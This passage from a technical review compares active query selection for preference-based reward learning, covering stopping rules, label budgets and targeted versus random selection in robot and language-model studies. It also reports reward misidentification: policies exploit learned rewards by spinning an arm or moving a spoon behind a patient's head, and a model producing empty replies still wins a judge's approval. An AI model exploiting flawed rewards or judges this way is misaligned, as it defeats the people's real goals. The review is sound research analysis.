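Information gain suggests a simple rule for ending the questions. Bıyık and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, give each query a cost, which can represent the person's time, how hard the question is to interpret or how many similar ones the person has already answered. The learner picks the query with the highest

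information gain − cost

and stops when even this best value is negative.

They argue that planning further ahead doesn't help a learner in this position. Because of diminishing returns, the total information from several more questions is at most the sum of what each would give if the learner asked it now. Each of those amounts is below the cost of its question, so the whole plan loses more than it gains. Conversely, if the best question's value is zero or more, asking it doesn't lower the expected total, so the learner has no reason to stop.

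The first half of the argument has the same gap as the withdrawn guarantee for information gain, because one answer can make another question more valuable. Suppose the pool has only two questions, about cups at 2 cm and 14 cm, with a reliable "about equal" button and a cost of 0.55 bits each. Both are worth 0.544 bits under the starting belief, so the rule stops at once. If the learner asks about 14 cm anyway, there is a ⅞ chance that the outer cup fails, and the question at 2 cm is then worth 0.592 bits. By continuing only in that case, the learner expects a net gain of

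−0.006 + ⅞ × 0.042 = 0.030 bits

The loss from stopping is tiny here, so the rule may well be a good approximation, but it isn't strictly optimal.

Another difficulty is that a bit of information can be worth very little. With the full pool of cups and the reliable button, the best question always gives 1 bit, whether θ is uncertain by 8 cm or by a hundredth of a millimetre. A learner that asks a question only when the information gain exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore never stop if the threshold were below 1 bit, and never start if it were above.

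The rule suits gradual preferences better, because each answer gives less information as the belief narrows. For the smoothed cup and a roughly Gaussian belief that starts out wide, the nth answer gives about 0.72/n bits if each question is the best available. With a stopping threshold of 0.05 bits per answer, the learner stops after about 14 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 cm. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, it stops after about 72, at 0.3 cm. The threshold determines the final precision, but the rule doesn't determine how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth.

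In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the cost from data. They simulated 100 users and noted when the cosine between the learned and true weights had levelled off, meaning that three successive values lay within 0.02 of each other. For each user they found the cost at which the rule would have stopped at that point, and they used the average for 100 new simulated users. They tested a constant cost and one that favours questions where a single feature differs much more than the others:

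cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

where ε is the constant they tuned. With both costs, they report that the rule stopped with a nearly optimal total of information minus cost in all four environments.

That total is the quantity the rule is designed to maximise, so the result shows that the rule achieves its objective on simulated people. It doesn't show that the learned reward was good enough when the questions ended. A cosine can level off because the pool has no useful questions left. Tuning the cost this way also requires the true weights, which are available only in simulation. The study with real people used a fixed number of questions, so it didn't test the rule.

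For a robot with a specific job, expected regret may be a better stopping criterion. In the blocked-tray example, one answer about a cup at 10 cm reduces the regret to zero. The learner could stop there, even though another question would still give a full bit of information about θ.

### Label budgets and human time

Published studies have used from a few dozen to several thousand answers. The last column of the table shows how long answering would take at 3 to 5 seconds per pair of short clips, the pace Christiano and colleagues measured. "History" marks studies from before 2025.

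| Study | Task | Who answered | Answers | Time at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (history) | Simulated robots | People | 700 per task | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 (history) | Simulated driving and ball-tossing | People | About 70 and 100 | 4 to 8 minutes |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Simulated driving and tossing, physical robot arm | People | 30 per task, 15 for each rule | 2 to 3 minutes |
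| Gleave and Irving, 2022 (history) | Text summaries | People (recorded answers) | 4,096 | 3.4 to 5.7 hours |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Simulated walking robot | Simulated person | 100 | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Zhou and Biyik, 2026 | Twelve simulated control tasks | Simulated people | 68 per task, including 8 to warm up | 3 to 6 minutes |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026 | Chatbot replies | A language model | As little as a sixth of the data in fixed datasets | – |

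For most rows, the last column is only a lower limit, because a person needs more than five seconds to read two summaries or watch a physical robot move twice. In the 2017 experiments, which also covered Atari games, human time per task ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both 2026 studies used simulated people or a language model in their main experiments, so they measure how many labels a method needs but not how much human time.

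Human time also doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of answers. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that showed whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as much human time because their clips were short. Computing the queries can also take longer than answering them. At the pace in the table, a person could answer Bıyık and Sadigh's 100 ball-tossing queries in five to eight minutes, but computing them one at a time would have taken hours.

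For chatbot replies, the number of labelled pairs can understate the amount of judging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* generates 30 replies to each prompt, and its selection rules send two of them to the judge. Of the older heuristics it compares against, one has the judge assess four replies for each labelled pair, and another has it assess all 30. Two datasets with the same number of pairs can therefore differ by a factor of 15 in the number of replies assessed. The reduction to a sixth was also measured with an automated judge, which is always available and doesn't get tired, so it is weak evidence of how many answers people would have to give.

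Robotics studies that use few answers rely on assumptions about the reward. A linear reward with four or five features has only a few weights to estimate, so 15 to 100 answers can be enough. Zhou and Biyik track a belief in 200 directions, and halving the plausible range in every direction would take 200 bits. Their 60 chosen questions can give at most 60 bits. Their network can still predict people's choices well if only a few of those directions matter for the test pairs, but 60 answers can't have settled the rest.

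## How targeted selection compares with random selection

In the cup example, targeted selection narrows the range of possible θ much faster than random selection. Suppose the person has the reliable "about equal" button and each query shows a central cup and one at a random distance between 0 and 16 cm. The first random query gives 0.72 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the query at 8 cm. Later random queries give much less, because most of them fall outside the range where θ could still lie. After n random queries, the remaining range averages 32/(n + 2) cm, compared with 16/2ⁿ cm after n bisecting queries.

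| Remaining range for θ | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 1 | 2 |
| 4 cm | 2 | 6 |
| 1 cm | 4 | 30 |
| 1 mm | 8 | 318 |

The advantage of targeted selection is small for a rough estimate and very large for a precise one. It also depends on which pairs are in the pool. If nine pairs in ten were obvious ties, such as two cups that both stand near the centre, random selection would need about 300 queries to reach a precision of 1 cm, and bisection would still need four.

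This learner tracks exactly which values of θ remain possible. Learners in experiments have to estimate their uncertainty about θ, and their results comparing targeted with random selection are much less one-sided.

### Walking and running robots

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated people who don't answer perfectly. Much earlier work had used a simulated person who always picks the segment with the higher true reward. The benchmark keeps this person as a reference and adds five others, each with one departure from it:

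- The first answers with Bradley-Terry noise.
- The second reverses 10% of answers by mistake, however easy the query.
- The third is short-sighted and mostly judges the end of the clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last.
- The fourth skips queries in which both segments are poor.
- The fifth answers "equal" if the rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of that length.

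Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on one task, a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers and ten runs of each method. The learner was PEBBLE with three reward networks. Besides random selection, they tested ensemble disagreement, the predictive entropy of a single network, and a coverage rule, which does not use the networks' predictions and selects pairs so that every candidate pair is close to a selected one. They also tested two hybrid rules that shortlist uncertain pairs and then select pairs spread across the shortlist.

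Disagreement and entropy led to better walking than all the other rules. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

The success of predictive entropy is a little surprising, because it gives high scores to ties. With the person who answers "equal", the two uncertainty rules drew more ties than the others, yet the robot walked better. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model more information. An "equal" answer about two different-looking segments is useful because it trains the network to give them similar rewards. On this robot, learners did better with "equal" answers than with perfect forced choices. A person who had to choose would answer such pairs almost at random, so entropy's advantage might shrink without the "equal" option.

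In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They trained a simulated running robot for two scripted people with conflicting wishes, one for speed and the other for little effort, and learned a separate reward model for each. One version of the learner scored ten times as many pairs as it needed and picked those with the highest entropy. Over five runs, it stayed modestly ahead of random selection on both objectives.

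Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour a query covers matters significantly more than which segments it shows. They compared clips of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step, with 300 queries per person. Robots trained on the shorter clips improved faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps of practice, while those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. However, longer clips take longer to watch, and a comparison with a fixed number of queries doesn't account for the extra time.

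Random selection is hard to beat in this setup for two reasons. The pairs come from an exploration phase in which the robot tries to reach as many different states as it can, so a random pair is likely to show two different behaviours. The task also needs few answers. In another test, 260 answers per person were enough for adequate policies, compared with a default of 3,900. Both results fit the earlier evidence for neural rewards. The 2017 ablation by Christiano and colleagues gave mixed results, and PreferenceEKF learned almost as well from random queries as from chosen ones.

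### A controller with few weights

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, applies the first action, then replans. Each plan minimises an objective function, which the learner infers from comparisons of trajectories.

The controller has to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. The simulated person prefers the trajectory that settles sooner, or the one with the smaller peak force if both settle at the same time. The learner starts with 20 labelled pairs and then chooses 20 more, one at a time, from a pool of 280. It picks the pair with the highest

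score = (½ − |p − ½|) × (distance to the nearest labelled pair + distance between the two trajectories)

where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. The first factor is largest when the prediction is least certain. On its own it would favour pairs of nearly identical trajectories, just as volume removal does, and the last distance counteracts this. (It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Because the score adds the two distances, an identical pair can still score well if it is far from all the labelled ones.) In the experiments, using both distances usually gave better results than using either one alone.

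With 40 answers in total, the controller settled faster than one that had learned from randomly chosen pairs. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also compared it with a controller trained on all 300 pairs, from 200 starting positions:

| | 40 answers, 20 of them chosen | All 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average settling time | 8.48 steps | 8.86 steps |
| Longest settling time | 13 steps | 17 steps |
| Starting positions where the simulated person preferred it | 101 | 99 |

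The study didn't test random selection with 80 or 150 answers, for example, so it doesn't show that random selection needs 300 to do as well. The learner also used extra information. After each answer, it fitted the objective twice and kept the version whose controller settled sooner in the worst of ten test runs. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that a real person would have to make this comparison, which would add about 20 answers to the 40. They tested a single system with error-free answers and report no repeated runs, so luck may account for part of the difference.

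A large benefit from targeted selection is still plausible here. The classical objective for such a controller is quadratic, and with six state variables and two forces it has at most 45 weights. A few well-chosen comparisons can constrain that many weights far better than they can a neural network.

### Random selection for language models

For a language model, two replies to the same prompt take the place of two trajectories. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested targeted selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the model's own probabilities imply a reward:

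implied reward = β log(probability of the reply under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's replies are least predictable, then picks the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Six automated judges supplied the answers: three reward models of different quality (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. They ran each combination three times. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's.

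Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations they report. Four of them show the range:

| Prompts | Judge | Model | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |

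Targeted selection's lead in the last row is uncertain because the runs with random selection had a standard deviation of 22 points. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with targeted selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

The clearest argument for the targeted rule is stability. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model's general abilities. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With targeted pairs, it barely changed. Given the standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, a single run probably accounts for most of each fall.

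Targeted selection did not provide this protection on other prompts. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both rules. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under the targeted rule and gained 1.1 under random selection. Each combination had three runs, so one unusual run can create or hide such a difference, and the evidence that targeted selection prevents collapse is weak.

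These results also cover only one kind of targeting, a rule that picks the pairs with the largest estimated margins. The model already predicts the answers to those pairs most confidently, so this rule is the opposite of selecting near-ties. In the cup example, it would start by comparing the central cup with one at 16 cm, where the expected margin is highest and the information gain is zero. The study is good evidence against this rule in this setting, but it doesn't test selection by near-ties, information gain or ensemble disagreement.

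### Large quality gaps in a varied pool

Large margins did help in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the replies to each prompt came from 30 different language models. Random selection drew two of the 30, and the automated judge's scores determined the answer. The paper introduces two rules that look for large gaps in quality:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two reward functions from the learner's belief, then pairs the best reply under one with the worst reply under the other.
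- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one reply would beat the other with the highest probability, on the most optimistic estimate of both rewards.

The table shows the improvement over the starting model on two measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The first is a fine-tuned language model's average score on four benchmarks, where differences below 0.008 could be noise. The second is a reward model's accuracy on a standard test, where differences below 0.02 could be noise.

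| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (widest bounds on the predicted answer) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (a large Qwen model against a small one) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The comparison is fair, and the difference is far larger than the noise.

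However, DeltaQwen gave the best fine-tuning results without collecting any judgments, because it always treats the 32-billion-parameter model's reply as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. The fine-tuning gains therefore need not come from information about preferences in the judge's answers. Much of the benefit probably comes from giving the language model a good reply to imitate and a poor one to avoid.

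The reward-model column is a better test of how much the learner learned about preferences. In that column, DeltaQwen did much worse than random selection, while DRTS and DeltaUCB still did better, by 0.034 and 0.061. InfoMax, the only rule in the table that selects purely for uncertainty, beat random selection by 0.019, just below the noise threshold. Choosing by the widest bounds can still lead to ties.

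The two studies probably got different results because their candidate replies came from different pools. Oh and colleagues drew all of theirs from the model they were training, so two replies to one prompt were often of similar quality. A pool written by 30 models of very different sizes contains much larger gaps in quality, which a random pair will often miss.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on problems with a correct answer. A language model solves each problem several times and treats its most frequent answer as preferred and its least frequent as rejected. An oracle, standing in for a human expert, then checks the problems with the least consistent answers and, among those with consistent answers, the problems that differ most from ones it has already confirmed. The model trains on the checked pairs, its own confident labels, and new problems it generates.

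On a set of school mathematics problems, one of the two models they tested started at 23.5% accuracy. After four rounds, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% |
| Entropy | 36.6% |
| Preference certainty | 37.3% |
| Certainty and entropy combined | 39.4% |
| COACT | 43.6% |

COACT's lead of 9 points over random selection overstates the benefit of choosing queries, because the full method also trains on extra data. The three simpler rules gained 2 to 5 points, which is a better estimate of that benefit. On harder competition problems, random selection led COACT 11.4% to 8.5% after the first round.

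Xu and colleagues also prove a result that shows how much the extra data alone might contribute. If N_o pairs have correct labels and N_ai pairs have labels that the model gave itself, with an error rate of ε, then

shortfall with correct labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_ai (1 − 2ε)² / N_o)

The shortfall is the gap between the learned policy and the best one. With 1,000 checked pairs and 4,000 self-labelled pairs, 20% of them mislabelled, the ratio is at least 1.56, however the learner chose the checked pairs. The theorem assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A model that keeps making the same mistake may violate this assumption, so COACT also has the oracle check some of the consistent answers.

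### When targeted selection is likely to help

The number of reward parameters seems to matter mainly because it affects how well the learner can estimate its uncertainty. With a few dozen weights, as in the controller, each answer constrains a substantial part of what is unknown. Targeted selection can also work with more parameters, since selecting queries by disagreement and entropy helped the walking robot with neural reward models. But with a large model, the learner needs a reliable way to identify which answers would change the model. Gleave and Irving's ensemble of fine-tuned language models lacked one, which may be why choosing queries didn't clearly help there.

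Trustworthy uncertainty is not enough on its own, because most of the pool may already be useful. A learner can check this before relying on a selection rule by scoring a random sample of pairs and dividing the highest score by the average:

advantage of the next chosen query = highest score / average score

When this ratio is close to 1, random selection will do almost as well as targeted selection, although this check is only as reliable as the scores. In the cup example with the button, the ratio is 1.4 for the first query. It rises to 22 once θ is known to within 1 cm, because only one random query in 16 then falls inside the remaining range.

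Choosing queries also has to save more time than it takes. If the person waits while the computer chooses, targeted selection saves time when

(random answers − chosen answers) × time per answer > chosen answers × computing time per query

Narrowing θ to 1 cm takes 30 answers with random queries or 4 with chosen ones. At 4 seconds per answer, choosing queries saves 104 seconds of answering, so it saves time overall if each query takes less than 26 seconds to compute. Volume removal would be slower than random selection when it chooses queries one at a time, because each takes over a minute to compute, but the batch version would be faster.

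For the same reason, the twentyfold computing time in Oh and colleagues' study may matter less when people are the judges. Their judges were programs that answer almost immediately, so three extra minutes per cycle were a large increase. If people spent a minute on each of 64 pairs, answering would take more than an hour, and the extra computing would matter little, provided that targeting reduced the number of answers at all.

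Together, the experiments suggest that targeted selection helps most when the reward has few parameters, useful pairs are rare, the learner's uncertainty estimates are reliable and answers are hard to get. This is an inference, because the studies differ in many other ways and none varies these conditions one at a time.

### Simulated answers and average scores

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated answers. The robot and controller studies computed them from a known reward or rule, and the language-model studies used automated judges or an oracle. Adikari and colleagues trained a robot from human answers, but the researchers gave the answers themselves, 200 each, and the test didn't compare selection rules. Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain with real participants but had no random baseline. On recorded human choices, Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection for chatbot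 replies, but Zhou and Biyik found no benefit for robot clips.

Targeted selection tends to look better with simulated people than it would with real ones, because many simulated people answer difficult questions as reliably as easy ones. Even the simulated person in *B-Pref* who makes mistakes is no more likely to make them on difficult questions.

The reported scores are also averages, and an average can look good even when the learned goal is wrong. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B gradually stopped replying. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, but the model's win rate, according to the judge, was still above 70%.

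None of the scores measures how accurately the learner locates the boundary between success and failure. *B-Pref* compared rules using a reward that changes gradually, and Lee and colleagues leave tasks with rarer rewards to future work. The controller study has a threshold, since it counts the masses as settled once they are within 0.05 of their resting position. But a quadratic objective has no threshold, so a controller can settle quickly even if the learner hasn't found where the person places the boundary.

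In the cup example, a learner with high average accuracy can still fail at the task. Suppose it estimates θ as 11 cm when the true value is 9 cm. It still correctly predicts whether the outer cup succeeds in 87.5% of random queries, and a robot using this estimate succeeds every time if it can reach the centre of the tray. But if a jug blocks the middle and the closest free spot is at 10 cm, the robot places the cup there and fails every time.

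## Goals that the available comparisons cannot tell apart

A selection rule can only choose among the pairs in its pool. Suppose a robot has recordings of itself moving around a room where the only red object is a cube. The person's goal might be "go to the cube" or "go to something red". Every trajectory that reaches the cube also reaches something red, so both goals predict the same answer to every query. Bayes' rule then gives

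new odds of cube against red = old odds × P(answer | cube) / P(answer | red) = old odds × 1

If the odds start at 50:50, they are still 50:50 after a thousand answers.

No selection rule can resolve this ambiguity. The distinction between these two goals adds nothing to any query's information gain, and two ensemble members that differ only in which goal they represent never disagree on a query. The maximum-regret score for the two goals is also zero, because both have the same best trajectory. The ambiguity is harmless as long as every cube is red, but it matters once the robot enters a room with a blue cube and a red ball.

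In practice, the two goals often overlap only partially. If one query in ten separates them, random selection takes ten queries on average to find one, and selecting by information gain should find one much sooner. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this on six small grid-world tasks. In three, the goal coincides with a colour or a position in 90% of training rooms, but not in testing. In the other three, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples vanish when the agent stops, so calm water looks like a sign of success.

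Neither information gain nor volume removal was significantly better than random pairs on any of the six tasks, with five runs each. Chen and colleagues did better by using information gain to pick a trajectory and then having the simulated person place it in a ranked list, which also shows how it ranks against every other trajectory on the list. In a larger test, this method learned the wrong goal in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 each for random pairs and plain information gain, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The results were possibly weak because the belief was a Gaussian over a network's weights, which may not have given both goals a reasonable probability.

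### New behaviour in the same setting

If the pool has no pairs that separate two goals, the learner has to make some. In Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, the learner first explores at random and trains a model of how the world responds to its actions. It then searches for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises

usefulness(τ) + λ log p(τ)

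where p(τ) is how plausible the trajectory is under the model. Usefulness takes four forms, each of which produces its own queries: high ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and distance from earlier queries. The queries with high predicted reward can expose behaviour that the learner wrongly considers good. Simulated users labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing pairs.

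In one test, the agent trained near its goal in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. Learners that could only ask about behaviour from the training setting never found out about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A learner that asked about imagined trajectories recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. A learner that asked about random positions across the whole map also learned, but more slowly, so access to new states mattered more here than the rule for choosing questions.

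The constant λ determines how far the imagined behaviour may depart from what is plausible. The trap test needed a low value because the agent could hardly ever reach the trap from its training corner. In a car-racing game, strictly feasible trajectories worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may find unrealistic ones hard to interpret. The model also needs suitable experience, since one trained on rooms with red cubes has little basis for generating a blue one. In a test with handwritten digits, the learner could ask about digits missing from its training setting only because its image model's training data already included them.

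Another approach trains several policies to behave differently. de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, trained four policies to drive a robot past a person to a destination. Each policy got a bonus proportional to

(weight that falls near the destination) × Σ (own action − other policy's action)²

A query shows two of the four policies' routes with the same start, destination and obstacles, so the answer can only reflect the route. The baseline compared four-second segments from different scenes, where much else varies. The simulated person preferred the route that stayed further away from them. After 15 queries, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 3.2 m, compared with 2.5 m for the baseline and 1.2 m before any queries. From 18 queries on, however, the baseline's reward model was more accurate. With 60 queries, the robot trained on the four policies' routes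 kept only 2.1 m away.

These policies act differently, but they may not differ on the goals in question. In the room with the red cube, four policies could take four routes to the same cube. No behaviour in that room can distinguish the two goals.

### Changing the setting

To separate them, someone has to paint the cube or bring in another red object. Sadigh's driving method already chose the starting state and the other car's actions along with the trajectories. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, make the setting itself part of the search, and Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, extend the method to a robot arm at a table. The settings they vary include the positions of objects and the type of ground along a delivery route. For each query, the search works as follows:

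1. The learner proposes a setting.
2. It draws reward weights from its belief, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each in that setting.
3. It computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and records the highest.
4. A Gaussian process uses the scores so far to predict the scores of untried settings. The learner next tries the one with the highest prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty.

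After a fixed number of rounds, the person compares the best pair found.

The cup example shows how large the change has to be. Suppose the tray stood at the same place on the table in every recording. The goal could then be "within θ of the tray's centre" or "within θ of that point on the table", and the learner considers both equally likely. Someone now moves the tray by d cm, and the person compares a cup at the tray's new centre with a cup at the old point, using the reliable "about equal" button. Under either goal, one cup succeeds for certain and the other fails if θ is less than d. The person therefore prefers one cup with probability d/16, and that preference settles which goal is right:

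| Distance the tray moves | Information about which goal is right | Total information, including θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 cm | 0.25 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 10.7 cm | 0.67 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 16 cm | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A small move often leaves both cups within the tolerance. If the learner already knows that θ is at least 8 cm, moving the tray by 4 cm gives no information. Moving it by 10.7 cm gives the most total information, because the person's answer also narrows θ, but moving it by 16 cm is better for identifying the goal.

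In the 2026 paper, Tung and colleagues report more accurate rewards from fewer queries than earlier methods, and participants in their user study reported a lower mental workload. The earlier version describes training on one grid world and testing on three others, and training on a small artificial street network and testing on real street maps. It assumes that the robot already knows the relevant features and that the true reward stays the same across settings. If colour isn't among the features or the adjustable properties of the room, the search will produce a blue cube only by chance, if at all.

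### Choosing how to explore

A learner can also plan its exploration so that the resulting comparisons are informative. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, choose K exploration policies together, before the person answers anything. Searching over all possible sets of trajectories would be intractable, so they work with how often each policy visits each state. The approximate Fisher information from one time step is

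Φᵀ ( (1/K) Σ diag(d_q) − d̄ d̄ᵀ ) Φ

where Φ lists the features of every state, d_q gives the share of visits that policy q makes to each state, and d̄ is the average over the policies. This is the covariance of the features across all the states visited. It's large in directions where the policies bring up different values, and zero where they never do.

In the cube example, suppose one feature is 1 when the robot reaches a cube and the other is 1 when it reaches something red. In the original room the two features are always equal, so their difference has zero variance whatever the policies do. In a room where the policies reached a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball equally often, the variance would be 0.5.

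When the number of states is finite, every local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, so the standard algorithm converges to the best set of policies. Each step of that algorithm is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Schacht and colleagues assume at the design stage that the person is equally likely to choose any of the K options, so they don't need to know the reward.

They tested the method on prompts for an image generator, where each action adds a word or phrase. Goals are easier to separate here than in the robot's room, because a prompt can specify a blue cube directly. A language model stood in for the user and picked one of four images at each of six steps. The learned reward predicted about 60% of the language model's held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with as few as ten episodes, while random exploration did worse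 as the data shrank. The method assumes a reward that is linear in known features, so it can't look for a feature missing from the list.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

All these methods help only if the belief includes the true goal. A candidate that is missing at the start has probability zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever people answer. The belief still narrows, towards the wrong candidate that predicts the answers best on average. If one wrong candidate assigns each actual answer about 7% more probability than another does, it gains 0.1 bits per answer, and after 100 answers its odds over the other have grown by a factor of about 1,000.

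Suppose the person reaches for the cup from the left, so a cup succeeds up to 11 cm to the left of the tray's centre but only 5 cm to the right. Every candidate uses the same θ for both sides. The person has the "about equal" button and makes no mistakes, but the learner allows for 10% wrong answers. Outer cups stand at random distances up to 16 cm, three quarters of them on the left.

The best-fitting candidate is θ = 11 cm. It is wrong only about cups between 5 and 11 cm on the right, which make up ¼ × 6/16 = 9.4% of the queries. That is within the allowance for mistakes, so after a few hundred queries nearly all of the belief lies close to 11 cm. Information gain is then small, and a rule that stops at low uncertainty would end the questioning. If the only free spot is 10 cm to the right, the robot places the cup there with high confidence and fails.

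Targeted selection doesn't correct this. Every candidate goal predicts the same answer whether the cup is on the left or at the same distance on the right, so nothing in the selection rule favors testing both sides.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A neural network can represent far more goals than a single θ, but it may still settle on the wrong one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks on 52,326 error-free simulated comparisons per task. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, and the networks received all the information that the true reward depends on. Tien and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards and on the true ones, with three runs each:

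| Task | Held-out pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the failed policy earned 277 under the learned reward, while the good policy earned 124. Under the true reward, the failed policy earned −27 and the good policy earned 129.

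The feeding task failed for much the same reason as the red cube example. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position (negative in front of the mouth, positive behind it) and the distance give almost the same ranking. The network learned the signed difference, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned more reward than feeding the patient. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms happened to do slightly better in the data, and the policy learned to spin the arm.

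Another test removed the true goal from the candidates. When the reward network's inputs left out what happened to the food, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so it was the reward network that needed the missing information. In the scratching task, the network had all the raw measurements but evidently couldn't combine them to detect a scratch. Adding an input that indicates whether a scratch has occurred greatly improved the results.

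Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in scratching. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for moving away from the behaviour in the training data, which made the results worse. In another test, they repeatedly added comparisons that included the latest policy's behaviour. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted answers well, but the policy still performed badly. That test used every available pair instead of selecting among them, so it doesn't show whether well-chosen queries would have done better.

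### How to detect a wrong goal

Held-out comparisons are the usual check on a learned reward, but they normally come from the same pool as the training pairs. A reward for "something red" would score 100% on held-out pairs from the room with the red cube. Pairs from changed settings are a better test, provided that someone thinks to change the feature that distinguishes the possible goals.

Answers that contradict the model's predictions can reveal a missing candidate goal. The learner can compare how often its predictions fail with how often it expected them to fail. In the example of the person reaching from the left, this comparison misses the problem because only 9.4% of predictions fail, which is below the expected 10%. Sorting the failures by side would reveal the problem, since they all occur on the right, but this requires a record of the side. Repeating a query that got a surprising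 answer also helps distinguish a slip from a real preference, because a slip usually won't recur. These checks cannot distinguish goals that predict identical answers.

In simulation, researchers can measure the distance between the learned and true rewards directly, but the result depends on which data they use. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true one than a reward learned from perfect answers on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that the resulting policies produced (0.164 against 0.130).

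A saliency map shows how the learned reward changes with each input, and making one doesn't require the true reward. For the feeding robot, the reward should stop increasing once the spoon moves past the mouth, but the map showed that it kept increasing. Someone has to know what the map should look like, though, and the map can't show an input that the network never receives.

Watching the optimised behaviour would have caught the spinning arm and the spoon behind the head immediately. But it requires a trained policy and may be dangerous on a physical robot, which is one reason Reddy and colleagues show people imagined behaviour with high predicted reward before the robot acts. In their navigation test, the full set of imagined queries reduced how often the learner misclassified a neutral or unsafe state as good. However, the observer sees only the settings that the robot or the model produces.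 In a room where the only red object is a cube, a robot that has learned "go to something red" drives to the cube every time.
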